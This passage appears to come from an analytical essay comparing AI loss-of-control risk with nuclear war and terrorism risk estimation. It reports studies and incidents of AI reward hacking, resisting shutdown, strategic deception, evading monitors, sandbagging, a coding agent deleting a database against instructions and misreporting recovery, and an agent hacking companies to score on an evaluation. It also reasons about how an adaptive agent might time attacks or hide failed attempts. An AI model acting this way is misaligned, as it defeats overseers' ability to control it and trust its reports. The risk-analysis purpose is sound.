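Carlsmith contrasts a misaligned AI agent with nuclear contamination, which spreads and is hard to remove but "isn't trying to not get cleaned up". A misaligned agent might try to avoid removal by copying itself to other machines, hiding what it was doing, or misleading the people investigating it. Pathogens and computer viruses are more like such an agent than contamination is, because they copy themselves, but they cannot plan.

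Carlsmith concentrates on AI systems that seek power because they might gain more access and use it to stop people from fixing a fault. A faulty system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing access allows, and it does not resist when someone steps in. People would probably notice the problem and fix it before it became a global catastrophe.

This is a good reason not to model a misaligned agent as a reactor accident, but it separates AI less clearly from nuclear war, because enemy governments also hide their plans and look for ways around defences. However, people run those governments, and analysts know a good deal about what people want and fear. They might have no such knowledge of an AI system whose goal arose by accident in training. The contrast also concerns only what such an agent would do if it existed, and gives no reason to think that one will.

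### Human decisions and the missing launch order

People can intervene when they decide whether to build a system, whether to release it, what permissions to give it and whether to keep it running after a warning sign. They can also delay its successor. In 2026, for example, OpenAI paused training its models after a security breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

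Carlsmith asks why anyone would release an unsafe system. If a cleaning robot killed its owners' cats, he says, the maker would soon recall it. He thinks AI companies may behave worse because each one gains from its system while the whole world bears the risk, and because rivals can get ahead by cutting corners. A system might also mislead its testers into believing it is safe, so that they release it.

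An AI catastrophe does not require anyone to decide to do harm, even though people have many chances to intervene. A nuclear war does require such a decision, because someone must order a launch or authorize one in advance. Both depend on earlier human choices, since people must build AI systems just as governments had to build and deploy their missiles.

A president who orders a nuclear strike knows that it will kill people, but an engineer who connects an agent to a company's payment system expects it to pay the bills. She would refuse only if she had some reason to suspect harm, and the agent may have passed every test. There may also be no single moment when a refusal would prevent the catastrophe. Training could produce the goal months before release, and thousands of customers could then gradually give the system its access.

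A refusal also achieves less when several companies are building similar systems, because another company can still release one. If a launch needs five people to cooperate and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will refuse and stop it. But if five companies each have a 20 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one releases it is also 67 per cent. These invented numbers treat the decisions as independent. Competition would probably raise the risk, since one company's release puts pressure on the others. Nuclear command has a similar weakness under predelegation, where several officers are given authority to launch in advance and any of them might use it.

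A single company's decisions are more like a launch sequence, because the company can stop its own system by declining to build, release or connect it. Its staff may be reckless even if they intend no harm. If they keep running an agent after seeing it evade its monitors, they have knowingly accepted a risk. With each such incident, the choice to continue becomes more like a leader's choice to keep missiles ready to launch on warning.

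Companies could solve part of this problem by holding back together. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, with treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed. According to a Fudan University summary of a report on such a mechanism, one laboratory would achieve much less by slowing down alone because its competitors would move ahead.

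Anthropic had also temporarily slowed some of its work by September 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued for coordination by likening a coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios. A chain reaction is a better comparison than a missile launch for a danger that nobody orders, although a chain reaction, like contamination, has no goals.

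Accidents might also push people to act. Carlsmith expects failures of growing severity, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and thinks people may well contain them and tighten the rules. He notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power. This response could fail if AI improves too fast for anyone to learn from the accidents, or if safer systems cost more or do less than risky ones. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after its release, until the gain from misbehaving outweighed the risk of being caught.

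### Whether agents would seek power

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts the third of the four steps. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he separates three claims. One is that power would help agents reach a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they will pursue it so far that humanity is permanently disempowered. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

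Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns agents that choose whatever earns the most reward. Suppose such an agent will end up in one state if it lets people shut it down, but can choose among three others if it stays on. If each state is equally likely to carry the highest reward, staying on is the best choice three times out of four. The theorem shows similarly that in much larger problems, keeping options open is best under most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states.

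Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown and keeping options open fall far short of taking over the world. Developers also do not choose rewards at random, so what holds for most possible rewards may not hold for the ones they choose. He finds it odd to assume that a system could be clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to understand why it shouldn't. Existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgements.

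An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, has a similar weakness. It divides the universe into regions and shows that an agent will strip resources from any region it does not care about, if it can use them elsewhere. Thorstad replies that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning, but that the question is whether an AI system would care as little about people. In the model, the system's designers could give the human region a high value. He also suggests other simple fixes, such as having the agent ignore any action that people would probably judge catastrophic.

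These objections work well against the theorems. The proposed fixes are less convincing because they assume that developers can use training to install the values and rules they want, which is the point in question in the first step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) extends his criticism to the informal arguments and concludes that they do not establish a strong enough form of instrumental convergence either.

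Carlsmith has conceded part of the point. In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. An agent may have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to. It has to care about outcomes in the world, and over a long enough period. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to use any computers it could hack. Going rogue, meaning seeking power in ways that people did not intend, must also look better to the agent than its best alternative. Carlsmith lists the factors in words, and as a formula they amount to

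p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > N

Here p is the agent's estimate of its chance of success, A is how much it values the power it would gain, and I is its reluctance to do what success requires. F is how bad it considers failure, and N is the value of its best option if it doesn't go rogue. Carlsmith's example is an employee who thinks she has an even chance of stealing $10 million. She has to weigh a life on the run with the money against her dislike of lying, the prospect of prison and how much she likes her job.

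For example, if A is 100, I is 20, F is 100 and N is 30, the agent goes rogue only when it thinks its chance of success, p, is above 72 per cent. Better monitoring could keep p below that level, and so could training that makes the agent more reluctant to deceive people. As p approaches 1, F stops mattering. An extremely capable system might also have so many routes to power that it could find one it had little reluctance about. Even a mild preference for having power would then be enough to make it go rogue.

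*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more formally for a similar view. It finds that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict what agents do if they have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. It does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and leaves open whether developers will find it hard to remove dangerous tendencies.

The replies support a narrower claim than the one Thorstad attacks. Most agents with limited power would have little reason to go rogue, but a very powerful one with the wrong goal might need only a weak reason. Anyone estimating the risk therefore has to consider how much power people let these systems have. One sufficiently capable agent that seeks power could also be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most agents don't seek it.

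### Evidence from tests

Experiments can show whether existing systems have the traits that the argument requires. In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight such traits in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). Some studies covered more than one trait, so there were 25 assessments in all.

| Trait | Meaning | Assessments | Verdict |
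|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Making and carrying out plans independently | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Creating and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursuing a goal that worked in training but goes wrong later | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how developers assign rewards | 2 | Weakly plausible |
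| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to get a result | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Three of the reviewers scored each study on whether it really measured the trait, whether it covered the whole trait, and whether its findings would apply in real use. "Weakly plausible" means the evidence points towards the trait but has serious limitations. It is not a probability and does not mean the danger is unlikely. Uuk and colleagues also apply this label to loss of control as a whole, to summarize the evidence on the separate traits. They do not combine the traits into an overall estimate, because nobody knows how the traits interact.

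The evidence on reward hacking shows why the verdicts are so cautious. In one study, researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the code that set their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1 per cent of the time, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it. The result makes the first of the four steps more believable, though developers might never train a model on such a series of tasks. The studies of self-preservation relied on staged crises, in which the models may have been playing a role or following instructions.

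The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the much more capable agents of late 2026. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet the verdict was still weak. But better evidence may be impossible to obtain responsibly, because no one should let a dangerous system escape to find out whether it can. Fault trees for nuclear war have a similar limitation, since no one can start a war to test them.

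*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It uses 29 sets of tests to score each model on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evading monitoring, then multiplies the three scores. A model with scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 would get 0.11 overall. Multiplication reflects the idea that all three are necessary, so a capable model with harmless motives gets a low score.

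The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Huang and colleagues then ran each one through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure when the model completed a harmful task without a monitoring system noticing. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rates, accounting for about 70 per cent of the variation between models. They predicted failure rates in particular scenarios much less accurately, with a correlation of 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

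The scores seem useful for deciding which models to examine first, but they are not probabilities of catastrophe. The researchers built the scenarios from the same traits that went into the scores, so we should expect some correlation between the scores and the results. The instructions in several scenarios also pushed the model towards the harmful task. A failure in those scenarios shows that a model will go along with a bad aim and can hide it, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model would form such an aim by itself.

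The two studies appear to disagree about situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues judged it weakly implausible, while Huang and colleagues found an average score of 0.71 and called it well established. Newer models may be better at it, but the tests also differed, and the reviewers worried that models might recognize a published test from their training data. Models that recognize a test do not necessarily act on that knowledge. In the newer study, the models averaged only 0.18 for deliberately underperforming and 0.21 for sabotage.

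Developers can also reduce the danger. Huang and colleagues retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, to correct its worst motives, and the share of harmful tasks it got away with fell from 32 to 25 per cent, with almost no loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which tricks the model was prone to helped too, but the model still got away with 22 per cent of the tasks.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

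Agents have also caused real-world harm that nobody asked for. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Nothing suggests that the agent was seeking power. The case shows that a clear instruction may not stop an agent that has the access to do damage.

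In a more worrying case in 2026, an AI system broke into two AI companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios describes the break-ins as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. That aim was harmless in itself, and the break-ins were a means to it, which makes them a real example of an instrumental goal. Sam Altman said this breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. Teknisk Ukeblad's account of a swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked OpenAI and another company may describe the same event, so the two reports should not count as separate evidence.

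The breach is stronger evidence for the first three steps than any laboratory test, because the companies were real. To cause a catastrophe, the agent would also have had to keep what it had gained after people noticed. Instead, the company reacted, much as Carlsmith expects after an early failure. Such incidents cannot yet be used to estimate a rate, because nobody knows how many go unreported or how many agents were running without trouble.

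### Catastrophe without a goal-directed agent

Some researchers expect people to lose control without any single AI system trying to take it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares a sudden loss of control with a gradual one. In the sudden version, a superintelligent system makes biological weapons and drones and wipes out humanity. Chin took this scenario from a work of fiction, and notes that people who predict a takeover seldom spell out the physical steps.

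In the gradual version, AI becomes good at most kinds of work and businesses adopt it widely. People lose their jobs, and many can no longer afford what they need to live. Eventually humans have little say in an economy that AI systems run. Nobody intends this result, many systems contribute to it, and no single event marks the loss of control.

Chin's historical parallel is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. A very large sell order, and the reactions of high-speed trading programs to it, wiped almost $1 trillion off American share values. None of the programs was designed to crash the market, so the case shows that automated systems can do great damage together without a shared goal. But nobody died, and because prices recovered within half an hour, the crash is a poor guide to a permanent loss of control.

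Carlsmith responds to scenarios of this kind by arguing that people can more easily correct systems that do not resist. This is persuasive for a trading program, which an exchange can switch off, but less so for systems that companies and governments depend on, because people would then resist the correction. A firm that went back to human workers might lose its customers to a competitor that did not, and a government might be unable to do without the tax revenue. The history of markets and unemployment is a better guide to this danger than the record of nuclear crises.

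## Estimating the probability of harm from an adversary that adapts

An adaptive adversary observes defences and chooses its actions in response. Terrorists and governments behave this way, and so might a misaligned AI agent that people are trying to restrain. When a reactor valve fails from wear, the timing doesn't depend on whether its backup is under repair, but an adaptive adversary might wait for that moment to act. An estimate that treats such an adversary's actions as random faults can be badly wrong, even if every number in it was accurate before the adversary reacted.

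### Three assumptions

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Fault trees depend on three assumptions, as do most estimates based on past rates. These assumptions hold to different degrees for the dangers compared here.

| Assumption | False alarms | Leaders in a crisis | AI agent with its own goals |
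|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts can list the failures in advance | Mostly | Only in broad classes | Only if its access is narrow |
| The rates do not depend on the defences | Yes, unless someone causes the alarm | No | No |
| Past rates resemble future ones | Roughly, until the equipment changes | Loosely, over decades | Hardly |

False alarms are the most like reactor faults. The 2013 fault tree counted alarms regardless of cause, so it did not depend on predicting causes that few people would have thought likely, such as the rising moon. The time of moonrise also does not change in response to NORAD buying a better radar.

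Leaders respond to defences. In 1958 the strategist Thomas Schelling warned that the United States could make itself less safe by threatening Soviet nuclear forces too effectively. If each side feared losing its weapons to a surprise attack, each would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. A new missile can therefore change the chance that the other side launches, and an estimate that treats this chance as fixed leaves out that effect. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), written for the US Defense Department, finds that traditional methods are hard to apply to nuclear war because direct evidence is scarce and the adversaries are intelligent and adaptive. It sorts the possible causes into seven classes, from preventive attack to unauthorized launch, and does not claim that the list is complete.

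All three assumptions are hard to justify for an AI agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that traditional hazard analysis works best when a failure starts with a broken part and the system does not learn, adapt or gain abilities. An AI system can lead to harm while working exactly as its developers trained it. The paper recommends a technique that starts with the losses people want to avoid, maps what controls each process, and looks for ways that control could fail. This can reveal dangers that a list of faulty parts would miss, but it does not produce a probability.

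An autonomous agent is comparable to an adversary only if it pursues a goal its operators would block. A coding agent that deletes a database by mistake is more like a faulty valve, and ordinary error rates are a reasonable guide to how often such mistakes will happen.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued over the same problem after the attacks of September 2001. The US Department of Homeland Security adapted methods from reactor safety and multiplied three numbers:

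risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm a successful attack would do. In 2010 Ezell and co-authors defended expected harm as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They saw no fundamental difference between basing such probabilities on current knowledge for terrorists and for natural hazards or machines.

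Brown and Cox objected in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that terrorists can use experts' estimates to choose their attacks. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. He carries out the third, so the ranking is wrong because he knew about it. A less confident attacker might try whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then predict his choice just as well, if he believed it came from the experts.

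Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B 60 per cent. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one of the plans or to 200,000 for both, and the attacker picks the plan that looks more likely to work. These numbers give the following expected deaths.

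| What the attacker can find out | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker chooses plan A if he finds that both plans would work. A conventional analyst would predict plan B and spend the whole budget defending against it, which is best only if the attacker learns nothing. Defending against both plans leads to 60,000 more expected deaths in that case, but 198,000 fewer if he can investigate both. Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the least bad worst case, which here is defending against both.

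Past data can mislead as well. In another of their invented examples, 46 per cent of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11 per cent of type B, so the defender concentrates on A. But skilled attackers nearly always chose A, and unskilled ones mostly chose B. Within each group, B worked about twice as often as A (91 against 50 per cent for the skilled, and 10 against 5 per cent for the unskilled). By concentrating on A, the defender would push attackers towards B and roughly double their success rate. A log of AI incidents could mislead in the same way if weak and strong models tend to try different things.

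Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods illustrated with toy examples would scale to real terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that a toy example is enough to disprove a general claim.

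Brown and Cox are right about the formula, but Ezell's doubt about scale still applies to the alternatives. Analysts can use game theory to work out each side's best move, but the National Academies note that the results are only as good as the analysts' knowledge of what the adversary knows, wants and has. Adversarial risk analysis, a related method that also models uncertainty about the opponent, suits cases with a few actors whose goals are fairly well known. The National Academies suggest it for a North Korean threat against the United States, but think it would be hard to use for opportunistic terrorists. A misaligned agent with an unknown goal seems closer to the terrorist case, though analysts could still guess at its instrumental goals, such as gaining access and avoiding shutdown.

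### Five routes to harm

A small calculation shows how much an adversary's choice can matter. Suppose there are five routes to some harmful outcome. An attempt by any of the first four has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and an attempt by the fifth has a 5 per cent chance. A hazard that strikes at random takes each route equally often, so its chance of success is the average:

(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 5) / 5 = 1.08 per cent

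An adversary that knows these probabilities takes the fifth route and succeeds 5 per cent of the time. If the defender closes that route, one in five random strikes does nothing, and the informed adversary switches to one of the other four routes.

| Situation | Random hazard | Informed adversary |
|---|---|---|
| All five routes open | 1.08% | 5% |
| One of the first four closed | 1.06% | 5% |
| Fifth route closed | 0.08% | 0.1% |
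| Fifth route closed, but a sixth exists with a 5% chance | 0.9% | 5% |

Closing the weakest point reduces the informed adversary's chances fiftyfold, but the random hazard's only about thirteenfold. Closing any other route does nothing against the informed adversary. The last row, the most worrying for AI, shows a defender who has overlooked the sixth route and believes the informed adversary's chance is 0.1 per cent when it is still 5 per cent. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the sequel to the 2023 report, says a reliable analysis must describe, at least in principle, every path to the outcome. Nobody can do this for a capable agent with broad access to computers and people.

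A poorly informed adversary is less dangerous. If it cannot tell the routes apart, it does no better than the random hazard, and if it mistakes one of the first four for the best, it succeeds only 0.1 per cent of the time. An adversary that identifies the fifth route half the time and otherwise picks at random succeeds 3.04 per cent of the time. If the fifth route has been closed and the adversary has not noticed, it may keep trying that route and failing. Secrecy therefore helps defenders somewhat, although an agent working inside a company's computers might be able to find out how the company's monitors work.

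These are chances per attempt, and the yearly risk also depends on the number and timing of attempts, which the adversary may control. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches a level he has chosen. Suppose a safeguard is down one day in ten, and the fifth route works half the time on those days and never on others. Its average chance of success is still 5 per cent, but an adversary that can recognise those days and wait for one succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If failures go unnoticed, the adversary can keep trying instead of waiting, and twenty independent attempts at 5 per cent give it a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Carlsmith's six probabilities do not separate an agent's decision about when to act from its chance of success, so anyone revising them would have to consider both.

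### What a clean record can show

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the chance of use were fixed at 1 in 27 a year, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of going that long without it, so the record is good evidence against a rate that high. It is much weaker evidence for distinguishing between lower rates. The chance of 81 years without use is 44 per cent at 1 in 100 a year and 92 per cent at 1 in 1,000, so the record favours the lower of these two rates by only about two to one.

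Years without an attack can also be evidence against a high estimate of its probability. According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, the physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear attack by terrorists on an American or European city was 20 per cent per year. If that had been the true rate ever since, the chance of going 19 years without such an attack would have been about 1.4 per cent.

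The rate of nuclear war has changed over time. The National Academies describe how Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and how a series of accidents in the 1960s led the United States to stop keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. As the Soviet Union neared collapse in 1991, President George H. W. Bush took bombers off alert and promised to eliminate battlefield nuclear weapons. A record without nuclear war helps us estimate an upper limit on the average rate over the whole period, but today's rate may be higher or lower than that average. The average is still somewhat useful because the main weapons of the 1960s have recognisable successors, and much the same kind of people control them.

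The abilities of AI systems change every few months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly rate of AI catastrophe doubles every six months. The total risk in the past then equals only about nine months of risk at today's rate. A record without catastrophes, however long, would therefore be good evidence only against a current rate above about four a year. The next two years would carry 15 times as much risk as the entire past. The rate could also fall if safeguards improved faster than abilities, but the record would not be evidence of that either.

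*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. But that limit holds only for attackers with the tools available in those years. Similarly, millions of hours of safe operation by agents that could not have escaped human control provide almost no evidence about the first agent that can. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a statistical model for continually updating AI risk estimates and treats risk as something that can change with a system's data, computing resources and deployment.

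### Near misses and hidden failures

Because catastrophes are rare, analysts also study near misses, as in the dataset of 60 nuclear incidents. This works best when failures are easy to see, as when a radar mistakes the moon for a missile attack, but governments and crews keep secrets. Kennedy guessed that the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis was at least one in three. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, looked back 26 years later and put it at no more than 1 in 100. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* notes that neither man knew about the danger aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 when he made his estimate. It eventually became known because people who had been there talked about it.

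An AI agent that failed to get round a safeguard might have good reason to hide the attempt, since its developers could retrain it or shut it down. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents make 20 harmful attempts in one year and monitors catch half of them. The next year, more capable agents make 100 attempts and monitors catch 5 per cent. Recorded near misses fall from 10 to 5 while attempts rise fivefold. The monitors would probably catch the clumsiest attempts, so anyone who studied only the caught ones would underestimate how often the others might succeed. An agent that was waiting for a better opportunity would leave no near misses, so its record would look the same as a harmless agent's.

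Experts at the 2026 workshop wanted an independent body through which companies could share information about incidents, and cited NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety as a model. Such a body would help with failures that a company knows about and would rather not publicise, but not with those that an agent had hidden from the company.

Developers have an advantage over nuclear analysts because they can put the same agent through a staged situation hundreds of times. In some of Huang and colleagues' simulated cases, the model could pursue a hidden aim while giving answers that looked obedient, and in others several AI systems could work together to get round limits that none could easily overcome alone. But *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) observes that testers face an adaptive opponent that may know it is in a test.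 If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind will give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested, but not of how it behaves in actual use.

### Scenario estimates and Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of estimating AI risk. Both were designed mainly for risks from misuse, such as a criminal using AI to break into a bank, though some researchers hope to extend them to loss of control.

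In the scenario method, Murray and colleagues choose a limited set of scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a means of attack. For each scenario, they first estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that every step succeeds, and the damage, assuming the attackers make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how much an AI system with a given score on a relevant test would change each number. A simulation like the one for the 2013 fault tree then estimates results such as the chance that damage in a year exceeds a given sum.

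Researchers have mainly tried this method on cyberattacks. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. The researchers also had language models produce estimates, and an expert separately checked for implausible values. To apply the method to loss of control, analysts would have to replace the number of attackers with the number of agents that have a harmful goal. Nobody can count those agents, and much of the disagreement about loss of control is over whether any will exist.

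A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, such as the quality of the malicious code that an AI system can write. Arrows show which quantities influence which others, so evidence about one changes the estimates of the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such networks as an improvement on the yes-or-no thresholds in AI companies' safety policies, which classify a model as risky or safe according to whether it exceeds a set level of ability. Analysts would start with expert estimates, weighted by the experts' confidence, and revise them as test results and incident reports came in.

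These networks can represent causes that several steps share. Suppose an attack has two steps, and a new AI system has a 10 per cent chance of being skilled at hacking. A skilled system completes each step 90 per cent of the time, and an unskilled one 1 per cent of the time. Each step then has about a 10 per cent chance overall, so treating the steps as independent gives 1 per cent for the whole attack. The correct answer is about 8 per cent, because a system that completes the first step is probably skilled enough for the second. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, even though AI abilities tend to improve together. Correcting this takes a lot of work because the number of possible pairwise links grows quickly, from 10 for 5 quantities to 45 for 10 quantities.

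Most risk models describe a likely attack against a fixed defence, so they don't account well for an opponent that adapts. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. Modellers can add time steps and reactions, but each addition requires more estimates that nobody has good evidence for.

The scenarios also cover only part of the danger, so the results may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company decide which weakness to fix first, but it cannot show that a system is safe. Cybersecurity analysts can at least start from MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of attackers' techniques, but no equivalent exists for loss of control.

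Checking the results is harder still. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but AI risk modellers have no catastrophes to compare with and few well-documented near misses. They can test parts of a model, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers in an experiment, but this gives no evidence about what an autonomous agent would choose to do.

Few experts know both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so some modellers ask language models for estimates instead. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the models estimating the risk are the same kind of system that poses it. More capable models might also give biased answers for strategic reasons.

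Workshop participants favoured using several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, which would be useful to know. But if every model leaves out the same route to harm, matching results would not protect against an adversary that finds it.

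## How severity is limited in nuclear war and in AI takeover

Two catastrophes can be equally likely to begin and still differ greatly in how many people they would kill. The chance that a death toll D exceeds some number x is a sum over the ways the catastrophe could happen:

P(D > x) = Σ P(sᵢ) × P(D > x | sᵢ)

Each sᵢ is a scenario, P(sᵢ) is its probability over some period, and the last term is the chance of more than x deaths if that scenario happens. The scenarios must not overlap. Launch orders, false alarms and the goals of AI agents mainly affect P(sᵢ). The last term measures severity, and it might carry over from nuclear war to AI even if P(sᵢ) does not.

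Forecasts on the website Metaculus show how much severity can matter. Users gave a 30 per cent chance that the world's population will fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100. They also estimated how likely it was that, if such a catastrophe happened, the cause would be AI (in the *Ragnarök Question Series*) or nuclear war (in a question opened in 2018). Two more questions, about AI (2019) and nuclear weapons (2018), cover the chance that the catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95 per cent.

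| | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe by 2100 | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that this is the cause | 22% | 25% |
| Catastrophe from this cause | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| Chance that it removes 95% of people | 5% | 30% |
| Loss of 95% of people from this cause | 0.33% | 2.25% |

The two catastrophes are about equally likely in these forecasts, but AI is nearly seven times as likely to reduce the human population by 95 per cent. The figures come from different groups of users between 2024 and 2026, so the products are only rough. The 30 per cent for AI is also unstable. It comes from 309 forecasters, but was 68 per cent when only 226 had answered Tamay's question in the *Ragnarök Question Series*. Using 68 per cent would raise the last entry for AI to 5.1 per cent.

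### What sets the toll of a nuclear war

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, according to RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Far fewer would explode in a war. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* explains why, using the American arsenal. Some warheads are in storage, and on an ordinary day in 2019, fewer than half of the rest were ready for rapid launch or likely to survive an attack. A president who waited out an attack would lose more, and some of the remainder would malfunction or fail to get past Russian defences. As an example with invented numbers, a country with 4,000 warheads might have 1,600 available and 700 ready or protected. If an attack destroys 100 of those 700 and a tenth of the others fail, 540 reach their targets.

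The death toll also depends on where the nuclear weapons explode. A few detonated at high altitude to damage electronics might kill hardly anyone directly, but the same weapons could devastate several cities. Metaculus users thought there was a 72 per cent chance that the first war with more than 100 nuclear detonations would kill over 100 million people within a month of the last detonation.

Leaders can also stop fighting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each exchange of strikes has a 70 per cent chance of leading to another, which gives the war a 24 per cent chance of reaching a fifth exchange. If broken communications make a ceasefire harder to arrange and the chance of continuing rises to 90 per cent, the chance of a fifth exchange rises to 66 per cent. Because a war could end after any exchange, nuclear death tolls could range widely, with many possible outcomes between the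 extremes.

Soot from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter, and the resulting famine could kill more people than the explosions. In 2016 the climate scientist Alan Robock told the Future of Life Institute's *X-risk News of the Week* that a war using less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenal could starve a billion people. One per cent of today's arsenal is about 120 warheads. Deaths cannot keep rising in proportion to the number of warheads used, because the full arsenal would then kill more than 100 billion people, far more than are alive.

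An estimate like Robock's depends on how much of each city burns, how high the soot rises, how long it stays there and how well people replace the lost food. Nobody has tested the models. The US military spent heavily on studying blast and ground shock, which destroy military targets, but had less success predicting fires, which produce the soot. The Pentagon leaves nuclear winter out of its planning.

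Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, raised similar doubts. Some questioned whether volcanic eruptions are a good guide to soot from burning cities, and pointed out that the results vary with the number, type, location and season of the explosions. Others distrusted the research because many of the researchers had campaigned for arms control. One team replied that alarming results might have led the researchers to campaign. The objection about motives is weaker, because a campaigner's model can still be right. The uncertain inputs are a good reason to use a wide range of estimates for famine deaths, but not to assume there would be none.

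### War aims and the attacker's own exposure

Governments usually fight for territory, for their own survival or to make an enemy give in, and none of these requires killing everyone. In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted enough weapons left after a Soviet attack to destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. That would have been slaughter on an enormous scale, but it was a level of damage he considered sufficient.

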